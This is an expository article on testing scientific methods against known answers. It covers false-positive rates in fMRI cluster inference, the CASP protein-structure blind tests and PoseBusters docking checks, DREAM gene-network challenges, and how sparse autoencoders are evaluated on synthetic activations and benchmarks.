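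SPM and FSL, two of the three packages, calculate $k$ from *random field theory*, a set of formulas for the behaviour of smooth random noise. The third, AFNI, uses a program called 3dClustSim, which repeatedly fills a three-dimensional grid with independent random numbers, smooths them with a Gaussian (bell-shaped) filter, and measures the resulting clusters. Both approaches are *parametric*, meaning they assume a particular mathematical form for the noise.

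A *permutation test* estimates $k$ from the study's own scans instead. To compare two groups, it repeatedly shuffles people between them, makes a new map each time, and records the largest cluster. The critical size is the size that only 5% of the shuffled maps reach. With a single group there is nothing to shuffle, so the test reverses the signs of randomly chosen people's maps. This assumes the noise is symmetric around zero.

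### Three million analyses of resting brains

Eklund and colleagues used scans of 499 healthy people resting in scanners in Beijing, Cambridge and Oulu. They invented four task schedules, such as alternating 10-second periods of activity and rest, and analysed the scans as if people had followed them. For each combination of settings, they drew 1,000 random groups and counted how many analyses found any significant effect. A correct method should normally find one in 3.65% to 6.35% of the analyses.

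The table's ranges for parametric cluster inference come from the AFNI developers' summary of these results in *FMRI Clustering in AFNI* (Cox, Chen and colleagues, 2017).

| Method | Analyses with a false positive (target 5%) |
|---|---|
| Parametric, single voxels | Around 5% or lower |
| Parametric, clusters at p = 0.001 | Mostly 5–15% |
| Parametric, clusters at p = 0.01 | Mostly 15–40%, highest 70% |
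| Permutation, clusters, two groups | About 5% |
| Permutation, clusters, one group | Often near 5%, highest 40% |

The famous 70% figure comes from a single combination of settings: the Oulu scans, one group of 40 people, a threshold of p = 0.01, and FSL with light smoothing. In their *Reply to Cox et al. and Kessler et al* (2017), Eklund and colleagues agreed that quoting the highest rate had given too pessimistic a picture.

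Some researchers used an informal rule that did even worse. They set a threshold of p = 0.001 and accepted any cluster of at least ten voxels, without calculating $k$. The study's preprint, *Can parametric statistical methods be trusted for fMRI based group studies?* (2015), reports that this gave a false positive in 50% to 90% of analyses for nearly every software option. Cox and colleagues, who never endorsed the rule, explain that it works poorly in other studies partly because it came from one with large voxels. Ten of the smaller voxels in the new analyses have about the same volume as 1.3 of the originals.

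The preprint also compared the methods on data from people performing tasks in the scanner. One cluster from a word-processing task had a corrected p-value of 0.018 with FSL's parametric method and 0.249 with a permutation test, so a researcher would have reported it as a finding only with the parametric method.

One FSL option, FLAME1, had much lower error rates than the others, often below 5%, largely because the benchmark used resting scans. FLAME1 estimates how much the response to the task varies between people. In resting scans nobody responds to the imaginary task, so the true variation is zero. FLAME1 doesn't allow negative estimates, so any error makes the estimate too high and the test too cautious. When Eklund and colleagues randomly split people who had done a real task into two groups, FLAME1 produced false positives as often as FSL's ordinary method.

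### Why chance produced such large clusters

The size of chance clusters depends on how strongly the noise in one voxel correlates with the noise in others. For clusters, random field theory assumes that the correlation between two points at distance $r$ has a Gaussian shape:

$$f(r) = e^{-r^2/2b^2},$$

where $b$ determines how far the correlation extends. Real scans have a longer tail. Cox and colleagues found that a mixture of two curves usually fits them well:

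$$h(r) = a\,e^{-r^2/2b^2} + (1-a)\,e^{-r/c}.$$

With $b$ = 5 mm, $c$ = 15 mm and $a$ = 0.7 (values chosen only for illustration), the two formulas give similar correlations at a distance of 5 mm, 0.61 for the first and 0.64 for the second. At 20 mm, the first gives 0.0003 and the second gives 0.08. Under the second formula, distant voxels still tend to rise and fall together, which makes large chance clusters more common. This matters most at p = 0.01, where clusters are large. At p = 0.001, clusters are usually too small for long-distance correlations to have much influence.

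Noise simulated in the usual way, by smoothing independent random numbers with a Gaussian filter, could not have exposed this error. A filter of standard deviation $s$ gives a correlation of $e^{-r^2/4s^2}$, which is exactly the assumed shape, with $b = \sqrt{2}\,s$. More smoothing widens the curve but never adds a long tail. Testing random field theory or 3dClustSim on such noise is therefore an inverse crime. The preprint notes that researchers had mainly validated fMRI methods on simulated data, probably because real scans are expensive. Eklund and colleagues could use real scans because other laboratories had made theirs public.

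The parametric methods also assume that the noise is equally smooth throughout the brain. In the real scans, the noise was smoother in some regions, such as the posterior cingulate (near the back of the brain), and false clusters appeared most often in those regions.

Guillaume Flandin and Karl Friston, who work on SPM, prefer another explanation. In *Analysis of family‐wise error rates in statistical parametric mapping* (2017), they point out that the formulas for cluster size are approximations that hold only for high thresholds, so the theory predicts a failure at p = 0.01. That may well contribute to the errors in SPM and FSL, but 3dClustSim doesn't use these formulas and also failed at p = 0.01. It should work at any threshold if its simulated noise is realistic. When Cox and colleagues gave it the long-tailed correlation, its error rates at p = 0.01 fell considerably, though many remained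 above 5%. The shape of the correlation is therefore an important cause but not the only one.

### The bug in AFNI

3dClustSim also contained a programming error for about 15 years. The program mishandled the edges of its simulated brain volume, where smoothing had mixed in zeros from outside the grid. This made large clusters too rare in the simulation, so the critical size was slightly too small. The AFNI team fixed the error in May 2015, after Eklund and colleagues reported it.

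In the example Eklund and colleagues gave, fixing the bug reduced the error rate only from 31.0% to 27.1% at p = 0.01, and from 11.5% to 8.6% at p = 0.001. SPM and FSL never had the bug, and their error rates were also too high. News coverage still treated the bug as the main story. *False-Positive fMRI Hits The Mainstream* (Neuroskeptic, 2016) collected headlines such as *Wired*'s "Bug in fMRI software calls 15 years of research into question".

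Cox and colleagues objected to the claim that AFNI's error rates were "particularly high". Eklund and colleagues defended the claim by citing one set of analyses in which AFNI's rates were 23% to 31%, compared with 13% to 20% for SPM and 14% to 18% for FSL, but they accepted that AFNI was not worse in every setting.

### How many findings were in doubt

*Cluster failure* originally stated that the results called into question some 40,000 fMRI studies, which was roughly the entire literature. Nichols publicly regretted the number within weeks. In the NISOx blog's *Errata for Cluster failure* (2016), he made a rough estimate of how many papers had used the worst setting:

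$$40{,}000 \times 0.80 \times 0.59 \times 0.79 \times 0.24 \approx 3{,}600.$$

The four fractions successively narrow the papers to those that had original data, corrected for multiple tests, used cluster inference, and set a threshold of p = 0.01 or looser. The same figures imply that about 13,000 papers had not corrected for multiple tests, which is the problem the salmon scan showed and arguably the more serious one. *PNAS* at first refused to publish a correction because it concerned interpretation rather than fact, but later agreed. The corrected text refers to "a number of fMRI studies" and to weakly significant results.

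A large, strong effect found with a faulty method would probably survive a better analysis. Kessler, Angstadt and Sripada (2016), in *Which Findings from the Functional Neuroimaging Literature Can We Trust?*, reanalysed the task data from *Cluster failure* with a permutation method that controls the false discovery rate. At p = 0.001, all but one of the originally significant clusters remained significant. At p = 0.01, clusters reliably remained significant only if their original corrected p-value was 0.00001 or less. Eklund and colleagues warned against applying that cutoff to other studies, since it probably depends on the software, the scanner settings, the smoothing and the number of people. Robert Cox, AFNI's main developer, said in Alzforum's *Software Flaw Casts Doubt on Past Task fMRI Studies* that the *Cluster failure* finding cast doubt on weak results but not on all of fMRI.

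SPM developers Flandin and Friston repeated the comparison of two groups of ten people, using the Beijing scans and a threshold of p = 0.001, and found acceptable error rates. They had kept the voxels close to their original size of about 3 mm, whereas Eklund and colleagues had resampled the scans to the default 2 mm. Mueller, Lepsien and colleagues (2017), in a commentary on *Cluster failure*, also found that results from random field theory depend heavily on this choice. So SPM's usual threshold can work well, but how well depends on the resampled voxel size, which few readers of a paper would think to check.

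### Whether resting scans contain no effect

The psychologist Scott Slotnick argued in a 2017 editorial that resting scans cannot serve as null data because they reflect the thinking people do at rest. Nichols, Eklund and Knutsson (2017), in *A defense of using resting state fMRI as null data*, replied that stray thoughts would create a group effect only if they followed the imaginary schedule in the same way in many people. This is unlikely, because all four schedules gave similar error rates. Nichols and colleagues had also found the long-tailed correlation in scans of people doing real tasks, and other researchers had found it in phantoms, which have no brain activity. When Nichols and colleagues randomly split people who had done the same task into two groups, false positives were just as common as in the resting scans.

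Slotnick had tested his own program on a different dataset and found no false positives. Nichols and colleagues examined the program's code and found that it, too, simulated noise by Gaussian smoothing. They also argued that one dataset is not enough to establish an error rate.

Flandin and Friston objected that Eklund and colleagues had given everyone in an analysis the same imaginary task schedule, so anything that happened at the same point in every scan could look like a response to the task. The permutation test's high error rates in single-group analyses suggested that the scans did contain such events.

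In *Cluster failure revisited* (2018), the original team tested this with two new schedules, each with two imaginary tasks and longer rests. In one, they randomised the order and timing for each person. The parametric methods did no better. The team then mapped the false positives from single groups and found many near the superior sagittal sinus, a large vein at the top of the head. In the Oulu scans especially, blood flow or other bodily processes had produced signals that happened to match the imaginary tasks in many people.

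After the team removed such signals with a program trained to recognise them and tested for both increases and decreases, the permutation test had the correct error rate for Beijing and Cambridge. For Oulu, they first had to retrain the program on scans from that site. The same cleaning did not fix FSL's parametric method.

Flandin and Friston were therefore partly right. For one-sample tests, the resting scans did contain some effects, so some of the highest error rates, including the 70%, probably overstate the fault in the software. In a two-sample test, signals that everyone shares cancel out and random assignment ensures there is no systematic difference between the groups, so the inflated rates in those tests are the strongest evidence against the parametric methods. Whether data are null depends on the hypothesis being tested, which also matters for randomly initialised networks used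 as null data in interpretability.

### Practice since 2016

By 2018, all three packages supported permutation tests, though SPM needed an add-on. Cox and colleagues had added a permutation test to AFNI, and when they used it to compare two groups, its error rate stayed between 3.65% and 6.35% at every threshold they tried up to p = 0.01. For designs too complicated for permutation, they recommended the long-tailed simulation with a threshold of p = 0.001 or 0.002. They were also developing a method that adjusts the critical size to the smoothness of each brain region.

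Parametric methods remain attractive partly because permutation tests can be very slow for complex models and cannot give a p-value below 0.0002 with 5,000 shuffles. Flandin and Friston add that parametric tests are at least as good at detecting real effects when their assumptions hold.

The 2018 paper estimated that about 2,500 of 23,000 fMRI studies had combined parametric cluster inference with a threshold of p = 0.01. Nobody can recheck most of these older results, because few researchers had shared their scans or complete statistical maps. Eklund and colleagues advise being especially sceptical of studies with no correction and of clusters that only just reached significance.

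Researchers now also use resting scans to test new methods. *Permutation-based true discovery proportions for functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging cluster analysis* (2020) uses the Oulu scans to compare two versions of a technique that estimates how much of a cluster is truly active. The parametric version usually gave no false positives, while the permutation version gave some, at a rate consistent with its target. Null data like these can't show which version detects more real activity.

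## Protein structure prediction and the CASP blind tests

To find out which method best detects what is really there, researchers need a test on real cases whose answers the developers don't yet know. Since 1994, protein structure prediction has had such a test, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP). Its results are a large part of why biologists believed in 2020 that the program AlphaFold2 could predict the shapes of most single proteins.

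### How a round works

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape. Laboratories can read its sequence cheaply, but measuring its shape, usually with X-rays or an electron microscope, can take months or years. Prediction programs estimate the shape from the sequence.

CASP uses the gap between measuring a structure and publishing it. Every two years, experimenters tell the organisers about structures they have solved or expect to solve soon but have not made public. For the 2024 round, CASP16, 56 experimental groups in 15 countries suggested 103 structures, according to *Protein Target Highlights in CASP16*. The organisers release the sequences, and entrants submit predictions before a deadline, which is typically three days for automatic servers and longer for human teams.

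Independent assessors then compare the predictions with the measured structures. They don't know whose predictions they are scoring, according to *CASP16 Protein Monomer Structure Prediction Assessment*. The rules in the Protein Structure Prediction Center's *CASP17* (2026) bar assessors from competing in the category they judge. The organisers put every prediction and score online, and the assessors publish their analyses in a journal. Entrants who don't submit a description of their method cannot give a talk at the conference.

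### Scoring a structure with GDT_TS

The best-known CASP score is the *global distance test, total score* (GDT_TS). It looks at one carbon atom, the alpha carbon, in each amino acid of the chain. A program shifts and rotates the predicted structure to bring as many of these atoms as possible within a given distance of their measured positions. It does this separately for 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms (Å) and averages the four percentages:

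$$\text{GDT\_TS} = \frac{P_1 + P_2 + P_4 + P_8}{4}.$$

An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, and a typical bond between two carbon atoms is about 1.5 Å long.

In a chain of ten amino acids where the same placement is best for all four distances, the errors might be 0.4, 0.7, 0.9, 1.5, 1.8, 2.6, 3.5, 5, 7 and 12 Å. Three atoms are within 1 Å, five within 2 Å, seven within 4 Å and nine within 8 Å, so the score is (30 + 50 + 70 + 90)/4 = 60.

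An older measure, the *root-mean-square deviation* (RMSD), squares the errors, averages them and takes the square root. Here it is 4.9 Å. If the worst atom were 30 Å out of place instead of 12 Å, the RMSD in the same placement would rise to 10 Å, but GDT_TS would still be 60. This is useful because one loose end of a chain can be far off in an otherwise good prediction. But GDT_TS leaves out most of the atoms and counts an error of 0.9 Å as no error.

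### From about 40 to about 90

Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2025) recall in *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* that assessors in the early rounds mainly asked whether the methods were any use. Even in 2016, the best methods scored only about 40 on the hardest proteins, which had no similar structure to use as a template.

In 2018, the first version of DeepMind's AlphaFold had a median score of 58.9 on these proteins, compared with 52.5 for the next-best team. The Protein Structure Prediction Center's *CASP17 call for targets* describes the 2018 round as the first in which most proteins' overall folds were predicted correctly. In 2020, AlphaFold2 had a median score of 92.4 across all targets and 87 on the hardest ones. It made the best prediction for 88 of 97 targets.

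Scores for single proteins have hardly risen since. Kryshtafovych and colleagues, who organise CASP, think that most predictions already agree with experiment as closely as experimental error allows. In 2024, an assessor used the predictions to suggest improvements to three of the measured structures. Large proteins are still hard to predict. The best prediction scored below 90 for 21 of the 54 proteins or parts of proteins in that year's round, and 18 of those 21 came from targets of at least 500 amino acids.

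### Complexes, RNA and drug molecules

Many proteins work only in complexes of several chains. CASP scores predictions of these complexes partly by F1 on the contacts between chains. The best scores rose sharply between 2020 and 2022, once entrants had adapted AlphaFold to complexes, and averaged about 0.8 in 2024. But that average uses only the best prediction from any group for each target. *Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16* found that the leading groups predicted only slightly more than half of the targets to high accuracy.

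The structures of antibodies bound to their targets are particularly difficult to predict. Programs infer many contacts from pairs of amino acids that have changed together during evolution, and an antibody has no such shared history with the molecule it binds. *Evaluating Deep Learning Based Structure Prediction Methods on Antibody-Antigen Complexes* reports that AlphaFold3, released in 2024, does much worse on antibody complexes that don't resemble its training data.

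For RNA, neural networks had no advantage over older methods in 2024, and nearly all predictions were poor when no related structure was available. Entrants usually got the standard base pairs right but missed the unusual ones. In one viral RNA, the closest prediction contained none of the six unusual pairs in the measured structure and added one that wasn't there. Kryshtafovych and colleagues think the main reason is a shortage of training data, since laboratories have solved far fewer RNA structures than protein structures.

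The 2024 round also tested how well programs place small molecules, such as drugs, in a protein. AlphaFold3, which the organisers ran as a control, beat every entrant, with a median error (RMSD) just over 1 Å. Specialists count anything below 2.5 Å as a success, but the organisers think a chemist deciding which compound to make next would want an error of 1 Å or less. About half of AlphaFold3's predictions met that standard.

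The organisers designed the 2026 round around these weaknesses. The Protein Structure Prediction Center's *CASP17 in numbers* (2026) lists 269 registered groups. In *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*, an article for the news agency Xinhua, Mao and Yang (2026) report that a team from Nankai University and the supercomputing centre in Tianjin came first overall for single proteins, complexes and immune complexes. The team also came first among servers for complexes of proteins with nucleic acids. Its system, EnsembleFold, runs several prediction programs and selects from their results. Rankings alone don't show whether these problems are solved, because even the best immune-complex predictions could be poor.

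### Which errors the design prevents

Only the experimental groups have the answers, so entrants can't adjust a method until it matches them, a practice Lionheart called tweaking. They can tune it on the targets from earlier rounds, but a method that fits only those will do badly on the new ones. This protection lasts only as long as laboratories keep supplying new structures.

Because CASP uses real proteins, there is no simulation formula for a method to exploit, which rules out the kind of artifact that misled causal discovery. Artifacts can still enter through the information that entrants receive. Before 2024, CASP always told entrants how many copies of each chain a complex contained, which a biologist may not know. In 2024, the organisers withheld this number at first, and many groups worked it out for about 70% of the targets, usually from related complexes. The earlier scores therefore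 came from a somewhat easier task than many users face.

Assessors can also change the scoring, for example by adding new measures. Where possible, they also apply the previous round's measures, so that people can distinguish better predictions from a change in scoring. According to the Protein Structure Prediction Center's *Multimer Predictions Analysis*, the 2024 ranking for complexes added up six measures. A method that exploited a quirk in one of them would gain less than under a single score, although the six overlap. A sister project, CAPRI, assesses the complexes separately.

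### What a high CASP score leaves open

A CASP score is still an average over a particular set of cases. Experimenters choose which proteins to study and can offer only the structures they solve. This favours proteins with a fixed shape, although many have long stretches without one. The choice can also be very narrow. In 2024, drug companies supplied all four of the main small-molecule datasets, and 189 of the 228 complexes involved one protein, autotaxin. Other researchers had already published structures of these drug targets with similar molecules attached, which probably helped the programs.

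Some categories contain too few targets to support firm conclusions. The most successful group on antibody complexes in 2024 scored poorly on three of the eight targets. If we treat the eight as a random sample, a 95% confidence interval for the group's success rate runs from about 24% to 91%. Comparisons between rounds are also uncertain, because the targets change. The assessors think part of the improvement in complexes between 2022 and 2024 may have come from easier targets.

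Reporting the best prediction from any group overstates the field's usefulness to someone who has to choose a prediction without knowing the answer. For single proteins, AlphaFold2's own confidence estimates largely solve this problem. When the organisers supplied about 8,000 models per target, the model with the highest confidence typically scored only about 0.02 below the best one on a 0-to-1 accuracy scale. Models chosen by the best independent methods scored about 0.05 below it. Choosing among models of a protein complex is harder.

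The most basic limit is that a correct structure doesn't tell a biologist what the protein does. The 2024 entrants also had to predict how tightly each drug-like molecule binds, which matters at least as much to a drug company as where it sits. The rank correlation (Kendall's τ) between predicted and measured strengths was only 0.42, so about 71% of pairs were in the right order, compared with 50% for guessing. Entrants did no better when they tried again with the measured structures, so errors in their predicted structures were not what limited them. Abriata and Dal Peraro (2025), in *Practical outcomes from CASP16 for users in need of biomolecular structure prediction*, likewise consider single proteins largely solved but the effects of mutations still difficult to predict.

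Many proteins also switch between shapes. Of ten 2024 targets with several distinct shapes, the assessors counted five as partial successes, and only one of those involved an accurate model of a previously unknown shape. The ground truth for such targets is also incomplete. For a piece of HIV's RNA, the closest prediction lay between the two observed shapes, and it might be wrong or might be a real shape that nobody has observed yet.

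### Docking programs that broke the molecules

*Docking* programs predict how a small molecule sits in a protein whose structure is already known. By convention, a prediction succeeds if its RMSD is at most 2 Å. Several neural networks had beaten the older programs by this standard. *PoseBusters* (Buttenschoen, Morris and Deane, 2023) then checked whether the networks' predictions were physically possible.

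Their software tests, among other things, whether bond lengths are within 25% of the accepted range, whether rings that should be flat are flat, and whether the molecule overlaps with the protein. The team set the limits loosely enough that nearly all the measured structures passed, so a failure is not just the result of strict limits.

They ran five neural networks and two older programs, Gold and AutoDock Vina, on 85 cases from the Astex Diverse set, a standard public collection. They then ran them on 308 newer complexes that none of the networks had trained on. The table includes DiffDock, the best of the five networks.

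| Program | Astex, within 2 Å | Astex, within 2 Å and physically valid | Newer complexes, within 2 Å and physically valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold | 67% | 64% | 55% |
| AutoDock Vina | 58% | 56% | 58% |
| DiffDock | 72% | 47% | 12% |

DiffDock went from first place to last of the three. Another network, TankBind, dropped from 59% to 6% on the Astex set once the physical checks applied. It often produced the wrong mirror-image form of a molecule, while a third network, Uni-Mol, stretched or squeezed the bonds. The older programs rarely make such mistakes because they mostly rotate the molecule's flexible bonds and penalise collisions with the protein. The networks had no comparable constraint, and RMSD measures only how far atoms are from their true positions on average. An average error of 1.5 Å is small compared with a whole drug molecule, but it is as long as one of the molecule's bonds.

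The networks did far worse on the newer complexes for a different reason. Most of the Astex proteins were nearly identical to proteins in the database that supplied the networks' training data, so the standard test partly measured what the networks had memorized. On the newer complexes, the networks did worse the less a protein resembled those in the database, and below 30% sequence identity they produced almost no valid predictions within 2 Å. Buttenschoen and colleagues conclude that testing on structures published after the training data is not enough, because a new structure can closely resemble an old one. This applies to CASP too, where a target's structure may be unpublished but similar to well-known ones.

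The comparison was somewhat unfair to DiffDock, which had to search the whole protein, while Gold and Vina searched a region centred on the molecule's correct position. But this disadvantage cannot explain the distorted molecules. When the team used a standard physical model to relax each molecule into a more natural shape, many of the networks' predictions became valid, though DiffDock still did worse than the older programs.

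The order reversed at CASP a year later, when AlphaFold3 clearly beat Vina. AlphaFold3 is a newer and different program, so the two results don't conflict. CASP's molecules were also relatively easy for a network because they resembled published ones, and Vina's weak result came mainly from one of the four datasets. Kryshtafovych and colleagues cite a study in which such networks were dramatically less accurate on novel complexes. Neither result therefore shows which kind of program to use on an unfamiliar protein.

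### DREAM and the supply of answers

Blind challenges have worked less well in fields where nobody can measure the complete answer. In 2010, entrants to DREAM, a series of challenges in biology and medicine, had to work out from measurements of gene activity which genes control which others. The four datasets came from a simulated network, the bacteria *E. coli* and *Staphylococcus aureus*, and yeast. The organisers disguised the gene names so that entrants couldn't look up the answers.

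*Wisdom of crowds for robust gene network inference* (Marbach, Costello and others, 2012) found that methods recovering much of the simulated network and some of the *E. coli* network did little better than chance on yeast. For *Staphylococcus*, biologists had confirmed too few links for the organisers to score the predictions. Even the list of known links in *E. coli* was incomplete. When the team tested 53 predicted links that nobody had observed before, the experiments supported 23, which scoring against the list would have counted as mistakes.

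The problem in DREAM was an incomplete answer key, which secrecy could not fix. A blind challenge needs someone who has the true answer or will soon get it, either by measuring it, as in CASP, or by planting it, as in blind audits of language models. The answer must also be more accurate than the best entries, or the scores can't reliably separate them, as is now happening with single proteins. Someone also has to keep finding new cases and running the test. D3R, a blind challenge for predicting how drug-like molecules bind, ran for some years but is no longer active.

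## Sparse autoencoders tested on synthetic activations and random networks

Nobody can run a blind challenge for sparse autoencoders (SAEs), because no laboratory can measure a language model's true features and reveal them afterwards. Researchers instead build artificial activations from known features and check whether an SAE finds them, or compare an ordinary SAE with one whose weights are partly random. Both kinds of test have shown that an SAE can score well on common measures even when it has learned little about the true features.

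### The equations and the assumption behind them

SAE's *encoder* turns an activation $a$ (a list of $n$ numbers) into a longer list $z$ of *latents*. Its *decoder* turns the latents back into an approximation of $a$:

$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,a + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{a} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

The function $\sigma$ sets most latents to zero. If $w_j$ is the $j$th column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, then $\hat{a} = \sum_j z_j w_j + b_{\text{dec}}$, so the SAE describes each activation as a sum of a few directions from its dictionary. In the original version, training minimises

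$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\|a - \hat{a}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_j |z_j|\Big].$$

The first term penalises reconstruction errors and the second penalises using many latents. Neither rewards a latent for matching one of the model's true features. Researchers hope that the accurate description using the fewest latents will also be the true one.

Newer versions differ mainly in how they choose the active latents:

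- *TopK* keeps the $k$ largest latents for each activation.
- *BatchTopK* keeps $k$ on average across a batch of activations.
- *JumpReLU* learns a separate threshold for each latent.
- *Matryoshka* SAEs must also reconstruct the activation from only the first part of the dictionary, which encourages them to put general concepts there.
- *Matching Pursuit* picks latents one at a time, each time choosing the one that best fits what is left over.

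The *superposition hypothesis* is that language models store their features as overlapping directions. This can work if few features are active at once. For example, three features can lie in a plane, with directions 120° apart. If only the first is active, with strength 1, the activation has a dot product of 1 with the first direction and −0.5 with the other two. An encoder that uses these directions and sets negative values to zero recovers the correct feature and strength. If the first two are both active with strength 1, the dot products are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so the encoder recovers the right features but at half their strength. If all three are equally active, they cancel out and the activation is zero.

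Synthetic activations built as a sparse sum of fixed directions satisfy the SAE's central assumption by construction, much as in an inverse crime, so failures on them are more informative than successes. When SAEs do badly on language models, people often suggest that real features may not be directions. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso point out that this can't explain failures on synthetic activations, where every feature is a direction.

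### Good reconstruction without the true features

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, drew 3,200 random directions in a space of 100 dimensions and built each artificial activation from about 20 of them. They gave every SAE 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active ones, which are the correct numbers. They measured reconstruction by *explained variance*,

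$$1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|a-\hat{a}\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|a-\mathbb{E}[a]\|^2},$$

which is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for one no better than always guessing the average activation.

In the first setting, every feature was active equally often. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs reached an explained variance of about 0.67, which researchers would normally consider reasonably good, but recovered almost none of the features. BatchTopK learned directions with a cosine similarity above 0.8 to only three of the 3,200 true features, while TopK recovered 99.9% of them.

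By a rough calculation, a dictionary that contains no true features can explain about 60% of the variance, which is most of the 0.67 score. Such a dictionary could consist of 3,200 new random directions, drawn independently of the true ones. The 20 closest to a given activation will have cosines of about 0.28 with it, so their squared cosines add up to $s \approx 20 \times 0.28^2 \approx 1.6$. Adding these 20 directions in proportion to their cosines, with the best overall scaling, explains a share of roughly $s/(1+s) \approx 0.6$.

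In the second setting, some features were active thousands of times more often than others, as seems to happen in language models. All four types of SAE explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and each of the other three recovered 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most frequent. With the frequencies used here, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all activity. The 58% that appear in fewer than one activation in a thousand account for less than 2%, so an SAE can miss them and lose almost no explained variance.

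### Whether the test was too hard

An artifact can lower scores as well as raise them, and this test may lower them by packing its features very tightly. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso measure crowding by the cosine similarity between each feature and its closest neighbour, averaged over all features. The average is about 0.15 in their benchmark, SynthSAEBench, which they estimate is similar to a billion features in a language model the size of Gemma-2-2B. Their formula gives about 0.36 for 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions.

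Suppose an encoder had the true directions and measured how strongly each activation points along them. An active feature of strength 1 would read about 1. An inactive feature should read 0, but its overlaps with the 20 active ones add an error with a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{20/100} \approx 0.45$, so about 40 of the 3,180 inactive features would read higher than 1. In SynthSAEBench, with 34 active features in 768 dimensions, the error is about 0.21, and on average far fewer than one inactive feature would read that high (treating all features as independent and equally strong).

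The small test is probably harder than a language model in this respect, though it is easier in another, because its features occur independently. TopK solved the equal-frequency version almost perfectly, so the task isn't impossible. Crowding doesn't fully explain the poor recovery either. When Korznikov and colleagues repeated the comparison on SynthSAEBench with 20 active latents, BatchTopK explained 80% of the variance, but the average best cosine between true and learned features was only 0.32. TopK again did best, at 0.64. The gap between reconstruction and recovery is therefore well supported, but the 7–9% figure comes from one unusually crowded simulation.

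### SynthSAEBench and the patterns it reproduces

Unlike the smaller test, SynthSAEBench includes correlation and hierarchy among features. The program draws correlated random numbers, one for each of the 16,384 features, and activates every feature whose number exceeds that feature's threshold. The thresholds make the most common feature active about 40% of the time and the rarest about 0.05%. The program also arranges 10,880 of the features in 128 trees, much as "golden retriever" falls under "dog" and "dog" under "animal". A feature can be active only if its parent is, and at most one of the features that share a parent can be active at a time.

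Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend SAEs with only 4,096 latents, because a language model presumably has more features than any SAE has latents. In their experiments, Matryoshka SAEs were best at matching the true directions and detecting when a feature was active, although they reconstructed activations poorly. Their F1 for detection peaked at about 0.88, while simple probes trained on the correct labels averaged 0.97.

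Researchers had already seen several of these patterns in language models. Matryoshka SAEs also score well there on tests of their latents despite weak reconstruction, and ordinary probes beat SAEs at detecting concepts. Allowing more active latents raises recall (the share of a feature's occurrences that the SAE catches) but lowers precision (the share of the SAE's detections that are correct). BatchTopK and JumpReLU perform almost equally well in both settings.

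This is better evidence of realism than matching summary statistics, because it concerns differences between methods. But the patterns were known in advance, so reproducing them was not a prediction. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also acknowledge that nobody knows how many features a language model has or how strongly they correlate, so those settings can't be checked directly.

Their most useful new finding concerns Matching Pursuit, which had the best reconstruction but matched the true features poorly. They kept the number of features fixed and varied the number of dimensions from 256 to 1,536. With fewer dimensions, the features overlapped more and the other SAEs explained less of the variance, but Matching Pursuit explained more, even as its match to the true features got worse. This is likely because a flexible search can nearly always find a combination of wrong directions that fits when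 directions overlap heavily. A researcher using a language model, where the true features are unknown, would have seen only the better reconstruction.

Rankings on SynthSAEBench still depend on how the experiment is run. Matryoshka SAEs ranked first in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's experiments, but Korznikov and colleagues found them last of four with both 20 and 100 active latents. The two teams measured recovery differently and used different training settings. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had also modified Matryoshka training to reduce the number of *dead* latents, which almost never activate.

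A generator can also leave out a property that matters outside language models. Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, studied activations with a large constant offset, which they measure by $\gamma = \|\mu\|/\|\sigma\|$, the size of the average activation relative to the variation around it. A latent whose encoder weights point away from a large offset can never become active. With 100,000 inputs, the expected share of latents that are dead for this reason before training starts is

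$$P(\text{dead}) = \Phi(-4.26/\gamma),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The share is almost zero at $\gamma = 1$ and about 39% at $\gamma = 15$, roughly the value for AlphaFold3. TopK SAEs lose further latents that never rank among the $k$ largest.

Experiments on synthetic activations with a controlled offset confirmed the formula, and $\gamma$ also predicted the death rates well across 454 combinations of real models and layers. The synthetic result transferred, helped by an experiment that varied one property to test a specific mechanism. Subtracting the average activation reduced the share of dead latents at the start from 98% to under 5% on AlphaFold3. SynthSAEBench adds an offset of length 0.5 to activations of average length 28, so it is not designed to test this problem. This matters less for language models, because Simon and colleagues could train SAEs without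 dead latents on every one they tried.

### Judging the metrics

Researchers evaluate SAEs on language models with indirect measures, many of them collected in a suite called SAEBench. David Chanin's *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, published in May 2026, audited six of these measures. It checked whether scores stay stable when the evaluation is repeated, how they change as an SAE trains, and whether they agree with the ground truth on SynthSAEBench.

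Two metrics failed, *spurious correlation removal* (SCR) and *targeted probe perturbation* (TPP). SCR starts with a probe trained to recognise, say, a profession from texts in which profession and gender always coincide. It then switches off the $N$ latents most associated with gender and measures how much of the probe's gender bias disappears. TPP switches off the $N$ latents that matter most for recognising one profession and checks whether this harms the probe for that profession more than the probes for other professions.

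For SAEs trained on Gemma-2-2B, SCR and TPP scores at $N = 500$ both fell over the course of training. On the synthetic data, a perfect SAE built from the true features scored lower than 11 of 35 trained SAEs on SCR at its usual setting of $N = 10$. At $N = 500$, SCR had a rank correlation of −0.64 with how well the SAEs matched the true directions, so better SAEs tended to score worse. The correlation between TPP at $N = 10$ and this match was close to zero.

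The most reliable metric was a version of *sparse probing* that uses 113 datasets instead of the original five. Sparse probing tests whether a few latents are enough to recognise a concept. Even the better metrics were poor at distinguishing similar SAEs. In the audit, four variants of a Matryoshka SAE were each trained three times, and only seven of 34 scores showed a difference between variants that was clearly larger than chance. On several others, the best variant changed with each round of training.

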